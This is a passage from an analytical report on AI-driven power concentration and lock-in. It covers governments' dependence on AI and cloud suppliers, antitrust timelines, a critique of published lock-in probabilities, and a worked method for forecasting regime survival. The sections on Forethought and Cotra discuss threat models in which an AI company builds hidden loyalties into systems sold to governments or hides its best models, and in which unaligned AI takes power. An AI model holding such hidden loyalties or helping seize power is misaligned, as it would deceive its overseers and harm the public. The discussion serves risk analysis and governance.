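An industry can lose elections and still block laws. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future noted after the vote, so a lobby needs only 41 senators to block it. Objections from Brockman's employees were a more immediate constraint, leading him to withdraw a planned $25 million donation after the Bores race.

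Mukunda compares AI companies to Britain's East India Company, which collected taxes, ran courts and had an army of about 260,000. In the 1770s almost a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned its shares or took its money. Parliament took away the company's territory and army only after the Indian rebellion of 1857, more than 90 years after the company gained the right to tax Bengal. No AI company has comparable powers, but the precedent shows that a legislature can keep its legal authority over a company for generations without using it.

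### The White House accord and the FTC inquiry

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Anthropic stayed on the blacklist after signing, so its dispute with the Pentagon remained unsettled.

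The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has real powers to enforce consumer-protection and competition law. In October it confirmed that it had issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It is seeking documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. If a company advertised its safety promises and then broke them, the FTC could treat this as deceiving consumers, which would give even a voluntary accord some legal weight.

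But this is a consumer-protection inquiry, and the penalties or better safeguards it could lead to would not give customers another supplier. The commission's staff addressed dependence more directly in a January 2025 report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. They warned that these deals could raise switching costs and limit other developers' access to computing power, but the report carried no penalties. The commission's chairman also sits on the White House's AI task force, so companies that stay on good terms with the president may have less to fear.

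### Europe's reliance on American suppliers

European governments have to worry about the US government as well as their suppliers. Synergy estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of the European cloud market in 2025. Moving from one to another would protect a customer against price rises, but not against the US government, because all three must obey American law.

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and he lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court itself. That June, a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never give French citizens' data to American authorities without French approval. These episodes show why one cannot rule out Washington cutting off a European government,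 though they don't show that it would.

Office software is the easiest part to replace. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software in about six months, finishing in October 2025. It expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against a one-off cost of €9 million. Staff complained of disruption, but the switch was clearly manageable. The International Criminal Court is also replacing Microsoft's office programs with a package from a company that the German government owns.

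Dependence on cloud computing and AI companies is much harder to undo. France and Germany launched Gaia-X in 2020 to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign clouds. It produced technical standards rather than a large cloud provider, and it admitted American cloud companies as members. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five very large AI computing centres. Amazon alone planned to invest about $200 billion in 2026 across its whole business, including warehouses and robots as well as data centres. Europe's leading model developer, the French company Mistral, has an agreement to supply the French armed forces, but it trains its models on Nvidia's chips.

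Switching to domestic suppliers can also mean a loss of quality that matters more than the higher price. Chatham House warns that customers who pay this "sovereignty premium" may have to give up the most advanced systems, and that moving to less tested products creates its own security risks. It also describes "sovereignty-washing", in which large foreign companies use artificial legal separations to present their existing services as local. It recommends keeping backups and more than one supplier for the most important functions, which is cheaper than replacing everything. This is probably the most realistic course for a European government in the next few years, because it limits the damage of a sudden cut-off without requiring a European rival to AWS.

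### European and British rules

The EU has the strongest rules on switching providers. Under the Data Act, a customer who has given two months' notice should normally be able to move within another 30 days. A provider that can show this is technically impossible may take up to seven months. Providers must let customers export their data, and sellers of basic infrastructure must also help them get comparable results from the new service. The law had some effect before these rules applied. In early 2024, soon after it entered into force, Google, Amazon and Microsoft stopped charging departing customers to move their data out.

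The Data Act makes it cheaper to leave a provider, but governments still have to do the work of moving, and in most cases the obvious new provider is also American. The Act therefore helps more with dependence on one company than with dependence on American companies in general.

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on large platforms, called gatekeepers, without requiring proof that they have broken competition law. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the act. The act covers cloud services in principle, but its automatic thresholds count users in a way that suits apps and marketplaces better than cloud services. The Commission opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in November 2025, more than two years after it named the first gatekeepers, and gave itself about a year to decide.

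Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and, in serious cases, order a model off the European market. A government whose offices depended on the model would hesitate to use that last power, and most of the possible replacements would come from the same country. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) asks whether democracies can govern technologies whose main infrastructure lies outside their political control. They can to some extent, because the companies want access to Europe's customers, but the threat of removing a model is credible only while Europe can manage without whichever company it threatens.

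Britain is no longer in the EU, so the Data Act does not cover it, and it has acted more slowly. The communications regulator, Ofcom, began studying cloud services in October 2022 and referred them to the Competition and Markets Authority a year later. In July 2025 the authority concluded that competition was not working well and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. As its main remedy, it recommended opening another investigation, into whether Amazon and Microsoft should face special rules.

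### China's control of its technology companies

The Chinese government can overrule its technology companies quickly. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the regulators stopped the $37 billion share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, two days before trading was due to begin. In December antitrust regulators began investigating Alibaba. By April 2021 they had fined it 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) and made it stop forcing merchants to sell only on its platform. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023.

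Other companies faced similar treatment. In 2022 regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion after it listed in New York against their wishes. State bodies took 1% stakes in units of Alibaba and of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. These stakes can carry a board seat or a say in what the company publishes. In 2025 regulators reportedly told large technology companies, including Alibaba, to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips, although the companies wanted it.

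No Chinese company is so entrenched that the state cannot control it. The campaign benefited some people, such as merchants who could now sell through Alibaba's competitors. But neither Ma nor Alibaba could realistically have challenged the decisions in an independent court, as Anthropic did in California. The campaign also contributed to Alibaba losing more than two-thirds of its market value in the two years after Ma's speech, as did a weak economy and new competitors.

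The Communist Party, rather than voters, gained firmer control over the companies, which hold records of what hundreds of millions of people buy, watch and say. Chinese law also requires them to assist intelligence work. Breaking corporate power in this way can therefore deepen authoritarian lock-in.

### Senegal's data centre and other importers

Countries that import nearly all their technology have fewer choices. In June 2021 Senegal opened a national data centre at Diamniadio, near Dakar. The government paid the cost of about €70 million with a Chinese loan and relied on Huawei for equipment and technical support. President Macky Sall told ministries to move their data there from servers abroad and presented this as a gain in digital sovereignty.

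Data stored in Senegal is easier for Senegalese courts and officials to protect. But Senegal replaced its dependence on foreign hosts with dependence on one Chinese supplier and one Chinese lender. It will need engineers and spare parts for as long as the data centre runs.

The African Union's experience suggests that leaving a supplier can be hard. In 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers at the union's headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China had built the headquarters, and Huawei had helped to equip it. China and the union's leaders denied the report, and the union signed a new cooperation agreement with Huawei the next year.

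American suppliers carry a similar risk. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended the accounts of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the EU had imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara sued in Delhi. The quick reversal shows that a large country's courts can have some influence over a foreign supplier, though the courts of a smaller country such as Senegal would probably have less.

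A government that imports AI can bargain with the United States or China by threatening to buy from the other, because both want its business. It can also run open-weight models from either country on its own computers. Nobody abroad can switch those models off, although the government will still depend on imported chips.

### What the antitrust cases changed

American antitrust law did eventually break up AT&T. The recent cases against technology companies have achieved much less.

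The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, but Mehta refused to order the sale in September 2025. He banned exclusive distribution deals and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, but let it keep paying to be the default. Google still handled about nine in ten of the world's searches in 2025. It appealed in January 2026.

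The ruling may matter more for AI than for search. Mehta's ban on exclusive deals also covers the Gemini app, so Google can't pay phone makers to exclude rival chatbots. He was cautious about harsher remedies partly because AI companies had begun to compete with Google.

The department's second case, about advertising technology, began in January 2023. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for the software that places advertisements on websites. The government asked her to make Google sell its advertising exchange. By the closing arguments in November 2025, almost three years after the case began, no court order had changed the market, and Brinkema worried that a sale could take years because Google would appeal.

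The FTC sued Meta in December 2020, arguing that it had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to eliminate competitors. Meta won in November 2025. Judge James Boasberg ruled that the commission had to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, and that it had failed to do so because TikTok and YouTube now competed for the same users. The ruling can be read as good news about competition, or as a sign that the law works too slowly, since a monopoly Meta held in 2020 would no longer have counted by the time the case was decided.

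| Action | Time taken | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| China's investigation of Alibaba | Under 4 months | A fine and an end to forced exclusivity |
| Pentagon's removal of Anthropic | About 7 months | Other companies' models replaced Claude |
| US advertising case against Google | 27 months to a ruling that Google broke the law | No remedy by then |
| British inquiries into cloud services | Almost 3 years | A recommendation to investigate further |
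| US search case against Google | Almost 5 years to a remedy | No exclusive deals, some data sharing |
| US case against Meta | Almost 5 years | Nothing |

The fast actions came from governments acting as customers or as authoritarian regulators. The slow ones gave companies a proper chance to defend themselves, which is worth some delay. But leading models have recently held their lead for about seven weeks each, and at that pace the lead could change hands 36 times during a case as long as the search case. Rules that apply in advance, such as the Data Act's, suit this pace better than lawsuits if regulators enforce them.

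### Whether national dependence is already under way

In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Kim, Lee and colleagues argue that "AI lock-in" is already emerging for individuals, societies and nations. They use the term to mean that people who rely too much on AI lose the skills to work without it, so an outage or a geopolitical conflict could cause serious failures. A government could regularly change suppliers and still be locked in by this definition.

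There is some evidence that people lose skills when they use AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics. After the clinics introduced AI, the share of examinations without it in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed.

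At the national level, Kim and colleagues work from detailed scenarios, which can show how a failure might unfold but not how far the process has gone. Reliance is certainly growing. More than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used its AI platform within five months of its launch, and one official told Vincent that he refuses to see work that his staff have not run through AI at least once. But widespread use doesn't show whether the Pentagon could still work without AI. The removal of Claude doesn't show this either, because the Pentagon replaced it with other AI models and nobody had to return to older methods.

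A fair test of how far a government office depends on AI would be to switch it off for a week and measure what stops working, much as hospitals rehearse for power cuts. Good evidence shows that national dependence is growing, but until governments publish such tests, there isn't enough evidence to claim that it is becoming irreversible.

The verdicts below are about dependence on suppliers, using the same definition of partial lock-in as before.

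| Government | Dependence on one company | Dependence on a few companies | Dependence on a foreign state | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Low for AI models, higher for Palantir's platform | High, but the companies are under American law | Low for models, high for chips made in Taiwan | No AI developer locked in; high |
| EU and United Kingdom | Moderate, mainly on Microsoft | High | High, on the United States | No single company locked in; medium. Partial lock-in to American suppliers as a group more likely than not; low |
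| China | Low | Moderate, but the state can overrule them | Moderate, for advanced chips and the machines that make them | No domestic company locked in; high |
| Senegal | High for its national data centre | High | High, on China for the data centre | Partial lock-in possible; low |

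## Published probabilities and what each one measures

Published probabilities of lock-in range from about 0.3% to 30%. Nearly all are for one regime or a handful of people controlling the whole world. None is for a particular country or industry becoming locked in, so they can't confirm or refute the verdicts above on China, Hungary or Nvidia.

The oldest figure is from 2008, when the economist Bryan Caplan put the chance of a world totalitarian government that lasts a thousand years at 5%. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes Caplan and adds a much lower estimate. The most detailed recent estimate is in nonplus's *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post for the research group Forethought. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has published its team's guesses about company heads. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, gives a range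 that other pages often copy. EA Crux Project's *Concentration of Power*, apparently an earlier version of the same wiki, rates narrower kinds of concentration.

| Source | Outcome | Region | Time horizon | Conditions | Method | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | Totalitarian world government lasting 1,000 years or more | World | Emerges within 1,000 years | None | Personal judgement | 5% |
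| 80,000 Hours | Stable totalitarianism | World, or possibly one large country | About a century | None | Three guesses multiplied | 0.3% |
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future | World | Superintelligence arrives this century | Superintelligence and solved alignment | Guesses for each route, plus a simple model | 23% |
| AI Futures Project | Head of an AI company becomes dictator | World | No date attached | No takeover by AI itself | Range of the team's guesses | 2–20% |
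| Longterm Wiki | Lock-in | Unclear | By 2050 | Unclear | No known survey or calculation | 10–30% |
| EA Crux Project | Economic concentration | Unclear | 5–10 years | None | Rating | 85% or more |

### Caplan's thousand years

Caplan's 5% is the probability that the government emerges at some point in the thousand years after 2008 and then lasts a thousand more. If it were equally likely to emerge in each century, that would be about 0.5% per century, which is close to 80,000 Hours' 0.3%, although the original figures differ by a factor of 16.

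His conditional probabilities explain his reasoning better than the 5% does:

| If this happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Only one country remains | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents stay free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening exists under extensive government regulation | 10% |

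The number of countries matters most by far, because a world government would have no foreign enemies to overthrow it. Caplan's estimates also imply that he put the probability of a single world state at 20% or less, since a quarter of that probability cannot exceed his overall 5%.

Caplan worries that fear of pandemics, climate change or AI could persuade governments to accept mass surveillance and central control. An international body strong enough to stop dangerous AI projects might therefore reduce the risk from AI but raise the risk of authoritarian control. 80,000 Hours agrees that this is a trade-off and does not claim to know how to resolve it.

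Caplan's 5% estimate is a poor guide to the effect of modern AI. He wrote four years before the image-recognition contest that gave Nvidia its start in AI, and the technology in his conditional estimates is genetic screening.

### The 80,000 Hours calculation

80,000 Hours multiplies three guesses about roughly the next century:

1. There is a 25% chance that new technology, particularly AI, makes permanent entrenchment possible.
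2. If it does, there is a 25% chance that a leader or group tries to use it for that purpose.
3. If somebody tries, there is a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.003125, or about 0.3%

The 25% chance that anybody tries looks low. The same article describes Chinese emperors who took immortality potions and Kim Il-sung's blood transfusions from young North Koreans. With 35 closed autocracies, it would be surprising if no ruler wanted a technology that could keep his regime in power forever. Using 90% instead of 25% raises the result to 1.1%. Also using 70% for the chance that the technology becomes possible raises it to about 3%.

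The 5% chance of success has the least evidence behind it, and it has to cover every attempt made in a century. If five rulers tried, each with an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 23%. 80,000 Hours chose a low number partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, so the estimate depends on people taking the danger seriously.

The calculation may also leave out part of the risk that the article describes. In one scenario, a government uses bought or stolen technology to entrench itself permanently in one large country, without dominating any others. The article suggests that control of one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to affect the long-term future. But a "decisive advantage" over rivals sounds more like a requirement for ruling the world. A government could fall far short of that and still be impossible for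 its own people to remove.

80,000 Hours calls the calculation highly simplified and invites readers to try other numbers. The estimated risk stays below 1% if the guesses change slightly, but not if several change a lot in ways that raise it.

### Forethought's 23% and its routes

The Forethought post appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong on 26 November 2026, as a link to the group's newsletter. The forum gives only a username for its author, nonplus. The LessWrong copy has one comment, so the estimate has had little public scrutiny there.

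nonplus puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, on two assumptions. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at almost all intellectual work, arrives this century. Developers also solve the alignment problem, so AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The threshold of 25 would include a body like China's Politburo, which had 24 members when the party chose it in 2022, but not the Central Committee of about 200.

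The post divides the risk into routes, each with a code. The two largest both involve a head of government:

- **A1:** an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI.
- **D2:** a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company.

Routes involving a head of government account for more than half of the total risk. Routes led by the head of an AI company account for about 8 percentage points, roughly a third of the total.

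In A1, the rulers already face few checks at home, so their main task is to get and stay ahead of other countries. China is the obvious candidate, but it still lacks the best AI models and chips. A1 would probably require China to overcome its chip shortage or steal American models, or the United States to slow down.

The leader in D2 has the opposite problem. A strong AI industry is nearby, but the biggest obstacle is the courts, legislature and army, which might refuse illegal orders. An AI company could supply systems loyal to the leader, one of the mechanisms Davidson and colleagues describe. In return, the leader could protect the company from its own biggest obstacle, regulators and prosecutors.

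The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is weak evidence about this route. The government replaced the company that refused its terms, so one company's refusal is not a reliable barrier. But supplying a defence department is very different from helping a president seize power, and American courts and voters have constrained the current president this year.

### Why company heads get only 8%

The main reason nonplus gives for the low figure is that a company would have to get past the state it operates under. Officials would probably notice its growing power, and they could use force or the law against it. Unlike a president, who already commands soldiers and police, a chief executive would have to build a comparable force in secret or gain control of the government's.

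The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra is less confident that governments could stop a company. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), she argues that if AI greatly sped up AI research, the leading developer could get so far ahead that police and soldiers would have no defence against its AI except that same AI.

The company could then build hidden loyalties into the systems it sold to the government, or keep its best systems to itself, as Davidson and colleagues also describe. Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and training models to obey the law rather than their maker. Outside inspectors would check both.

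She does not give a probability, and her argument depends on progress being very fast. A commenter, Linch, replied that the government is more likely to nationalise AI companies, wholly or in part, and decide whom their models obey. That would support the low figure for company heads but increase the danger from heads of government.

The dispute depends on whether officials would notice a company's growing power in time to act. Anthropic announced its refusal, but a company that hid its best model would give officials less warning. It would still need enormous data centres and electricity supplies, which are hard to hide and easy for a state to cut off. It is therefore reasonable to rate heads of government as more dangerous, but the exact ratio is not well established.

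AI Futures Project team members have guessed at the chance that the head of an AI company becomes "effectively dictator of the world", with answers ranging from 2% to 20%, assuming that AI itself does not take over. Forethought's 8% total falls within that range, but it allows for groups of up to 24 people, while the AI Futures Project's range covers one person and would be higher if it included small groups. The wide spread within one team also shows that the available evidence leaves the probability very uncertain.

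### From 23% to an unconditional figure

The 23% applies only to futures with superintelligence and solved alignment. To find how much those futures contribute to the overall risk, multiply by the chance that both conditions hold. With illustrative chances of 70% for superintelligence this century and 60% for alignment if it arrives:

0.70 × 0.60 × 0.23 = 0.0966, or about 10%

The 60% has to be the chance of solving alignment if superintelligence arrives. It should not reflect any extra optimism about alignment that comes from expecting AI to progress slowly.

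Other reasonable inputs change the result a good deal:

| Superintelligence this century | Alignment solved, if it arrives | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 3% |
| 40% | 60% | 6% |
| 70% | 60% | 10% |
| 95% | 50% | 11% |
| 95% | 80% | 17% |

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a one-in-three chance that within a year AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government if nobody slows development, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). In his public lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he hopes society will do better.

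The 10% estimate excludes the 58% of futures in which at least one condition fails. On these numbers, superintelligence does not arrive this century in 30% of all futures. A small group could still take control with weaker AI, but it would need more human helpers. In the other 28%, superintelligence arrives without solved alignment. AI might then take power from everyone, including would-be dictators, a catastrophe this estimate does not measure.

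The full calculation therefore needs one more guess, the chance that fewer than 25 people take control in those other futures. If that chance is 2%, those futures add about one percentage point, and the total is 11%. If it is 10%, they add six points, and the total is over 15%. The 10% total without those futures is a minimum, given the other inputs.

Better alignment increases this danger in the calculation, because AI that reliably obeys its controllers is more useful to someone seizing power. Raising the chance of solved alignment from 60% to 90% raises this danger's contribution from 10% to 14%. It also reduces the share of futures with unaligned superintelligence from 28% to 7%, so this is not an argument against alignment research, though solving alignment would still leave open whom the AI should obey.

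Holding the 23% fixed while changing the other numbers is also a simplification. If superintelligence arrived very suddenly, alignment would be less likely to succeed and, if Cotra is right, one company would be more likely to get far ahead of everyone else. A slower arrival would give researchers more time to solve alignment, and rivals and legislatures more time to react.

### Why 0.3% and 10% are so far apart

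The converted Forethought figure is still about 30 times 80,000 Hours' estimate, mostly because the two differ on what happens once the technology arrives. 80,000 Hours puts the chance that somebody then attempts entrenchment and succeeds at 25% × 5%, or 1.25%. nonplus puts the corresponding chance at 23%, about 18 times as high. The estimates for the technology itself are closer. 80,000 Hours gives technology that makes entrenchment possible a 25% chance, and aligned superintelligence has a 42% chance in the illustrative numbers above.

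Part of that difference is in the outcome being estimated. Twenty people could control the world's future without totalitarianism if they left everyone else a good deal of personal freedom. A totalitarian party might share real power among hundreds of officials, and so not meet the Forethought threshold. Neither case would automatically meet Stead and Hobbs' definition of extreme power concentration, which also requires entrenchment.

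The methods also tend to shift the estimates in opposite directions. 80,000 Hours multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps, so each added step lowers the estimate, even if that step is nearly certain or can be bypassed. The Forethought estimate is built from probabilities for separate routes, and listing more routes tends to raise it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found in 1994 that people usually judge an event more likely when they consider its possible causes one by one.

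Routes can also overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be added. If one future involves both a company's hidden loyalties and a president's emergency powers, counting it under both routes makes the total too high. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, told 80,000 Hours that she expects several factors to work together rather than a single route to lead to concentrated power. She is especially worried that people will lose the ability to understand what is happening, because change is too fast or because powerful people deliberately create confusion. That loss of understanding could make every route easier at once, which someone who judges each route separately could easily miss.

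The Forethought model does not provide independent evidence to settle the matter. nonplus says that the ranges are wide and that they mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into parts is still useful, because it lets a critic object to one part. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* asks for this kind of scrutiny of the pathways and mathematics behind seemingly precise claims about catastrophe. It was written by career critics of environmental alarm who admit that they have no special expertise in AI. Their warning about precision is still fair, because no data support choosing 23% over, say, 15%.

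### The Longterm Wiki's 10–30%

The Longterm Wiki's range of 10–30% for lock-in by 2050 looks like a summary of expert opinion, but no known survey supports it. The wiki cites the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the 80,000 Hours article on stable totalitarianism, but that article cannot be the basis for the range because its estimate is 0.3% over about a century. The wiki's figures are 30 to 100 times as high for a period about a quarter as long.

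The gap might be smaller if the wiki uses "lock-in" for something milder, such as a few companies dominating an industry. In that case, the range needs evidence about the milder outcome and should not appear beside estimates of permanent world dictatorship. Without a survey or calculation behind it, repeating the range on other pages does not make it more credible.

Expert surveys have asked about related subjects. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and more than half said that authoritarian control through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern. This measures worry rather than likelihood, since people can be extremely concerned about something they consider improbable. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 75 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely various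 causes were. One of these causes was deliberate misuse of AI, which includes much besides lock-in.

Some specialists rank the danger without giving a number. Dean Ball writes in *These Parchment Barriers* that his Strategic Futures team at OpenAI considers concentration of power the largest and most serious AI risk in the long run, though he stresses that the piece gives only his own views. This ranking doesn't tell readers how likely the risk is, since a risk could rank first at 3% or at 40%. Experts also disagree about what the danger is. In *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar notes that they differ on how small the controlling group would be and on whether company heads or heads of state are the greater threat.

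There seems to be no established forecasting question about lasting global lock-in either. A good one would be hard to write, because nobody could confirm for centuries that a regime was permanent, and a forecaster who correctly predicted a world dictatorship would be unlikely to collect any winnings. Questions about nearer events, such as whether a named ruler will leave office by a certain date, are much easier to score.

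### Regions and partial lock-in

None of these estimates is broken down by region. Route A1 covers only cases where an autocracy ends up controlling humanity's future, so its probability does not include cases where the government only becomes impossible to remove at home. 80,000 Hours includes the loss of a single country among its scenarios but gives it no separate probability.

None of them covers partial lock-in either. The EA Crux Project comes closest. For the next five to ten years, it rates economic concentration at 85% or more, barriers to obtaining computing power at 90% or more, and regulatory capture (companies gaining control over their regulators) at 70%. The first two ratings may mean little more than that existing concentration will continue, since the project notes that five firms already control over 80% of AI cloud services.

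Dividing up a world estimate doesn't give regional figures either. Fewer than 25 people can take control of the whole world's future in only one way at a time, so the probabilities of the different ways cannot add up to more than 100%. But partial lock-in can happen in many countries at once. China, Russia and Belarus already meet its definition, so the open question for them is how long it will last. A 10% chance of world control by a tiny group could still be correct.

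## Making an estimate for a region or sector

Nearly all published probabilities of lock-in are for the whole world, so anyone who wants one for a single country or industry has to estimate it. The method below gives an imagined autocracy about a 67% chance of surviving until 2050 and about an 18% chance of lasting 200 years. The first figure depends partly on how often real regimes have fallen, but the second depends almost entirely on a guess about how likely near lock-in is.

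### The steps

1. Define the outcome and the date. "Will the country stay authoritarian?" is vague, because one autocracy may replace another. "Will the same regime hold power without a break until the end of 2050?" is much better, provided the forecaster also adopts a rule for when a regime ends, such as that of Geddes and colleagues.
2. Choose a comparison class. A narrow class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer endings to count. Monarchies have fallen at about 2% a year, but with only twelve falls on record, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 3.5%.
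3. Set a base hazard. For a party-run autocracy, the post-war record suggests about 3% a year.
4. Adjust for AI. The evidence allows for very different effects, so it is better to write down several possible hazards and give each a weight than to settle on one.
5. Add outside shocks that the record does not cover. Past hazards already reflect ordinary wars and coups, and adding those again would count them twice. An attack by an enemy with far better military AI would be new.
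6. State a range. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable inputs and report the lowest and highest results.

The base hazard assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is risky even without AI. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, used data from 1955 to 2003 to build a model that distinguished countries about to become unstable from stable ones two years ahead, with more than 80% accuracy. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model performed relatively poorly in more recent years, and that the Arab uprisings alone did not explain the decline. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

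### An imagined autocracy

Imagine a party-run autocracy at the end of 2026 that uses AI heavily for surveillance. Every input in this example is illustrative.

| Scenario | Weight | Yearly hazard | Chance of surviving to 2050 | Chance of lasting 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI changes nothing | 40% | 3% | 48% | 0.2% |
| AI halves the hazard | 40% | 1.5% | 70% | 5% |
| Near lock-in | 20% | 0.1% | 98% | 82% |
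| Weighted average | | | 67% | 18% |

The calculation for the 24 years to 2050 is:

(0.4 × 0.97²⁴) + (0.4 × 0.985²⁴) + (0.2 × 0.999²⁴) ≈ 0.67

The middle scenario already assumes a larger effect from AI than the evidence firmly supports, since the results of Frantz and colleagues tentatively suggest a cut of about a third at most. No data support the 20% weight on near lock-in.

Averaging the three hazards before calculating survival underestimates the chance that a regime lasts a long time. The average hazard of 1.82% gives a 64% chance of surviving to 2050, which is close to the correct answer, but a 2.5% chance of surviving 200 years, when the correct answer is 18%. A regime that lasts two centuries very likely has a tiny hazard, and the average leaves out that possibility.

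Economists face the same problem when they don't know which interest rate to use for the distant future. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proved that the lowest possible rate eventually determines the answer, however unlikely that rate is. He advised averaging the results from the different rates rather than the rates themselves.

Suppose every scenario in the example also includes a 0.5% chance each year that a new kind of foreign attack topples the regime. The regime's chance of surviving to 2050 then falls from 67% to 59%, and of lasting 200 years from 18% to 7%. A regime can't be close to lock-in unless it is safe from foreign enemies as well as from its own people.

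### What surviving to 2050 would prove

If the regime is still in power in 2050, the weight on near lock-in should rise from 20% to only about 29%. That is the share of the 67% that comes from the near lock-in scenario:

(0.2 × 0.976) ÷ 0.666 ≈ 0.29

The increase is small because the regime had, on average, a 59% chance of surviving even in the other two scenarios. The regime would have to last about 70 years, until 2096, before near lock-in became more likely than not.

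In this example the regime's hazard is constant, and only the observer's estimate of it changes. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) compares this to watching a radioactive atom of an unknown type. The longer the atom goes without decaying, the more likely it is to be a slow-decaying type, even though the atom itself has not become more stable.

A similar effect can make the members of a group seem to get stronger over time. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), a study of hard drives, explains that the failure rate of a mixture of reliable and unreliable models falls even if no drive improves, because the unreliable ones fail first. If old autocracies fall less often than young ones, it may be because the fragile ones have already fallen.

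Surviving an uprising would be stronger evidence of near lock-in than many quiet years. Suppose an ordinary autocracy survives half of all mass uprisings and a nearly locked-in one survives 95%. Surviving one uprising would raise the probability that a regime is nearly locked in from 20% to 32%, a slightly larger increase than 24 years in office would produce. Surviving three would raise it to 63%, if the outcomes were independent.

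Forecasts based on age alone can be reliable, but their ranges are too wide to be very useful. The astrophysicist Richard Gott assumed only that the present is a random moment in a thing's life. This implies a 95% chance that its remaining life will be between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. According to Ord, this range was correct for 94% of the 313 world leaders in power when Gott published the rule in 1993, assuming that the few who remained would leave by the age of 100. For a 40-year-old regime, the rule gives a range of 1 to 1,560 more years.

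### How much the weights matter

| Weight on a 3% hazard | Weight on 1.5% | Weight on 0.1% | Chance of surviving to 2050 | Chance of lasting 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 62% | 17% |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 71% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 59% | 3% |
| 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% | 61% | 7% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 74% | 34% |

People who disagree about whether AI halves the hazard will still give nearly the same chance of lasting 200 years. In the top two rows, a large shift of weight between the 3% and 1.5% hazards moves that chance only from 17% to 19%. Changing the weight on near lock-in from zero to 40% moves it much more, from 3% to 34%. With the original weights, raising the hazard under near lock-in from 0.1% to 0.5% cuts the chance from 18% to 9%.

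A fair estimate is that this imagined country has a 59% to 74% chance of surviving to 2050. For a 200-year horizon, it would be more honest to report the weight given to near lock-in, and the reasons for it, than a survival probability.

### A dominant company

A company can lose its dominance because a rival overtakes it, a new technology makes its product unnecessary, or a regulator breaks it up or opens its market. It faces all these threats at once, whereas only one of the autocracy's three scenarios can be true. The forecaster therefore multiplies the chances of surviving each threat instead of averaging them.

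Suppose the yearly hazards are 5% from a rival, 3% from a new technology and 1% from a regulator. These numbers are also illustrative.

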